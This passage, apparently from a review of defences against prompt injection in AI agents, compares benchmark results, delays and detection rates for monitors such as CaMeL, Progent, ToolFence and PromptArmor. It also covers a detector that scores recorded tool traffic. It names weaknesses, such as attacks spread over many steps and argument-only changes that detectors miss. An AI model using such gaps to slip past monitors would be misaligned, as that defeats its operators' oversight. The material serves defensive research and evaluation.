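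An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already 0.09% without these safeguards, so this result is only weak evidence that the classifier works. In a harder test, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research designed artificial attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after improvements. The classifier is a better reviewer than most people but gives no guarantee about any particular call. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

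### Open-ended tasks on AgentDyn

The strongest monitor in the four-monitor study did not reduce the number of tasks the larger model completed, but those tasks were short and their permissions were known in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for less predictable work, with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan after seeing a result and to follow at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. By their count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan.

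*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later repeated many of the comparisons using other models. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, and the attack success rate. The GPT-4o figures come from Li, Wen and colleagues, and the Qwen3.5-35B figures from Wang, Liu and colleagues.

| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Qwen3.5-35B | Attack success, Qwen3.5-35B |
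|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 68.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% | 68.3% | 28.4% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 91.1% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | – | – | 45.0% | 4.5% |

CaMeL's fixed program completed none of these tasks. Tool Filter chooses the tools that seem necessary at the start and hides the others, even if the agent later needs them. Progent can update its permissions, but it often failed to choose the right ones when the set of tools was larger. Its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until it blocked almost everything useful.

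Progent's 91.1% attack success rate with Qwen3.5 is hard to believe, because a control that only blocks calls should not nearly triple the undefended rate. The reproduction may have been faulty. DRIFT's fall from 30% of tasks to none also suggests that these results depend heavily on the model and configuration.

Li, Wen and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise stopped to ask and left tasks unfinished. AgentDyn therefore measures these controls without human approval. If a person had reviewed Progent's added permissions, for example, some of the failed tasks might have succeeded, though with more approval prompts.

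ROPE, which bases its policies on where content came from, preserved much more of the agent's usefulness than the older systems did. AuthGraph also did so in its own authors' tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues did better still with a program that repeatedly rewrites the software around the agent and builds only on versions that preserve its usefulness. The version they selected completed 65% of tasks with Qwen3.5 and let through 0.9% of attacks. However, the program used AgentDyn's tasks to choose among versions, so that version could score lower on unfamiliar tasks.

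### The same attacks in ToolFence's tests, and the delay

Li and colleagues ran ToolFence and 11 other defences on the same benchmarks, so they can be compared on tasks that the older systems can complete. These results are for Llama 3.3 70B. AgentLAB spreads its planted instructions over many steps.

| Defence | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
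| None | 59.8% | 15.5% | 82.1% |
| PromptArmor | 56.5% | 1.1% | 65.1% |
| SecAlign | 48.1% | 1.5% | 45.6% |
| IPIGuard | 57.6% | 2.2% | 50.4% |
| AttriGuard | 54.4% | 0.0% | 42.2% |
| CaMeL | 37.1% | 0.0% | 40.2% |
| ToolFence | 57.5% | 0.0% | 38.3% |

PromptArmor, a detector that only cleans the incoming text, looks nearly as secure as a full monitor on AgentDojo, so a tester who used only that benchmark would see little reason to install anything more. But it stops relatively few attacks on AgentLAB, where even the best systems let more than a third succeed.

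Delay depends mainly on how often a defence calls a language model. In the AgentDojo timings mentioned earlier, an undefended agent took 6.3 seconds on average. PromptArmor took 9.5 seconds, slightly less than ToolFence. CaMeL took 81.7 seconds because its planning model may have to write its program several times.

In another test, the agent took 1.8 times as long with ToolFence as with no defence, and 3.6 times as long when a language model judged every call. Slightly more attacks also succeeded when the language model judged every call than with ToolFence. ToolFence is faster partly because it reuses earlier decisions about the same kind of permission. Without that reuse, the agent took 2.4 times as long as with no defence.

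Human approval can take longer than any of these. The volunteers who saw a full log took a median of 38.6 seconds per decision, so two approvals would take about as long as CaMeL's entire delay. A person also has to be available, which rules out approval for agents that work overnight.

### Detecting attacks in recorded tool traffic

A detector that only watches tool calls adds no delay, because the calls do not have to pass through it. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained such detectors on recorded MCP sessions to recognise attacked sessions. They analyse a session after it ends, so their results can prompt an investigation but cannot be used to block a call in that session.

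Zavrak measures accuracy by the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The detector's accuracy was 0.64 using only tool names and basic facts about arguments and responses, and the best version using the text of the arguments and responses reached 0.975. An organisation that keeps only metadata for privacy reasons therefore gets little from this method.

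The test design matters as much as the data. When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the metadata detector's score rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because it had learned to recognise the tasks. On a second set of sessions, with shorter and subtler attacks, the best text-based score was only 0.784.

Even the best detector would produce many false alarms where attacks are rare. It caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal ones. If one session in a thousand contained an attack, then in 10,000 sessions the detector would catch about nine of the ten attacks and raise about 709 false alarms. Only one alarm in 77 would be real. Whoever checks the alarms would tire of them, just as users tire of answering permission prompts.

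The detector is also weakest against changed arguments, the threat for which PACT and AuthorityFlow were designed. In one test, a version of the detector found 87% of attacks that changed both the arguments and the responses, but only 37% of those that changed the arguments alone. The recorded traffic may contain neither the user's request nor the source of an argument's value.
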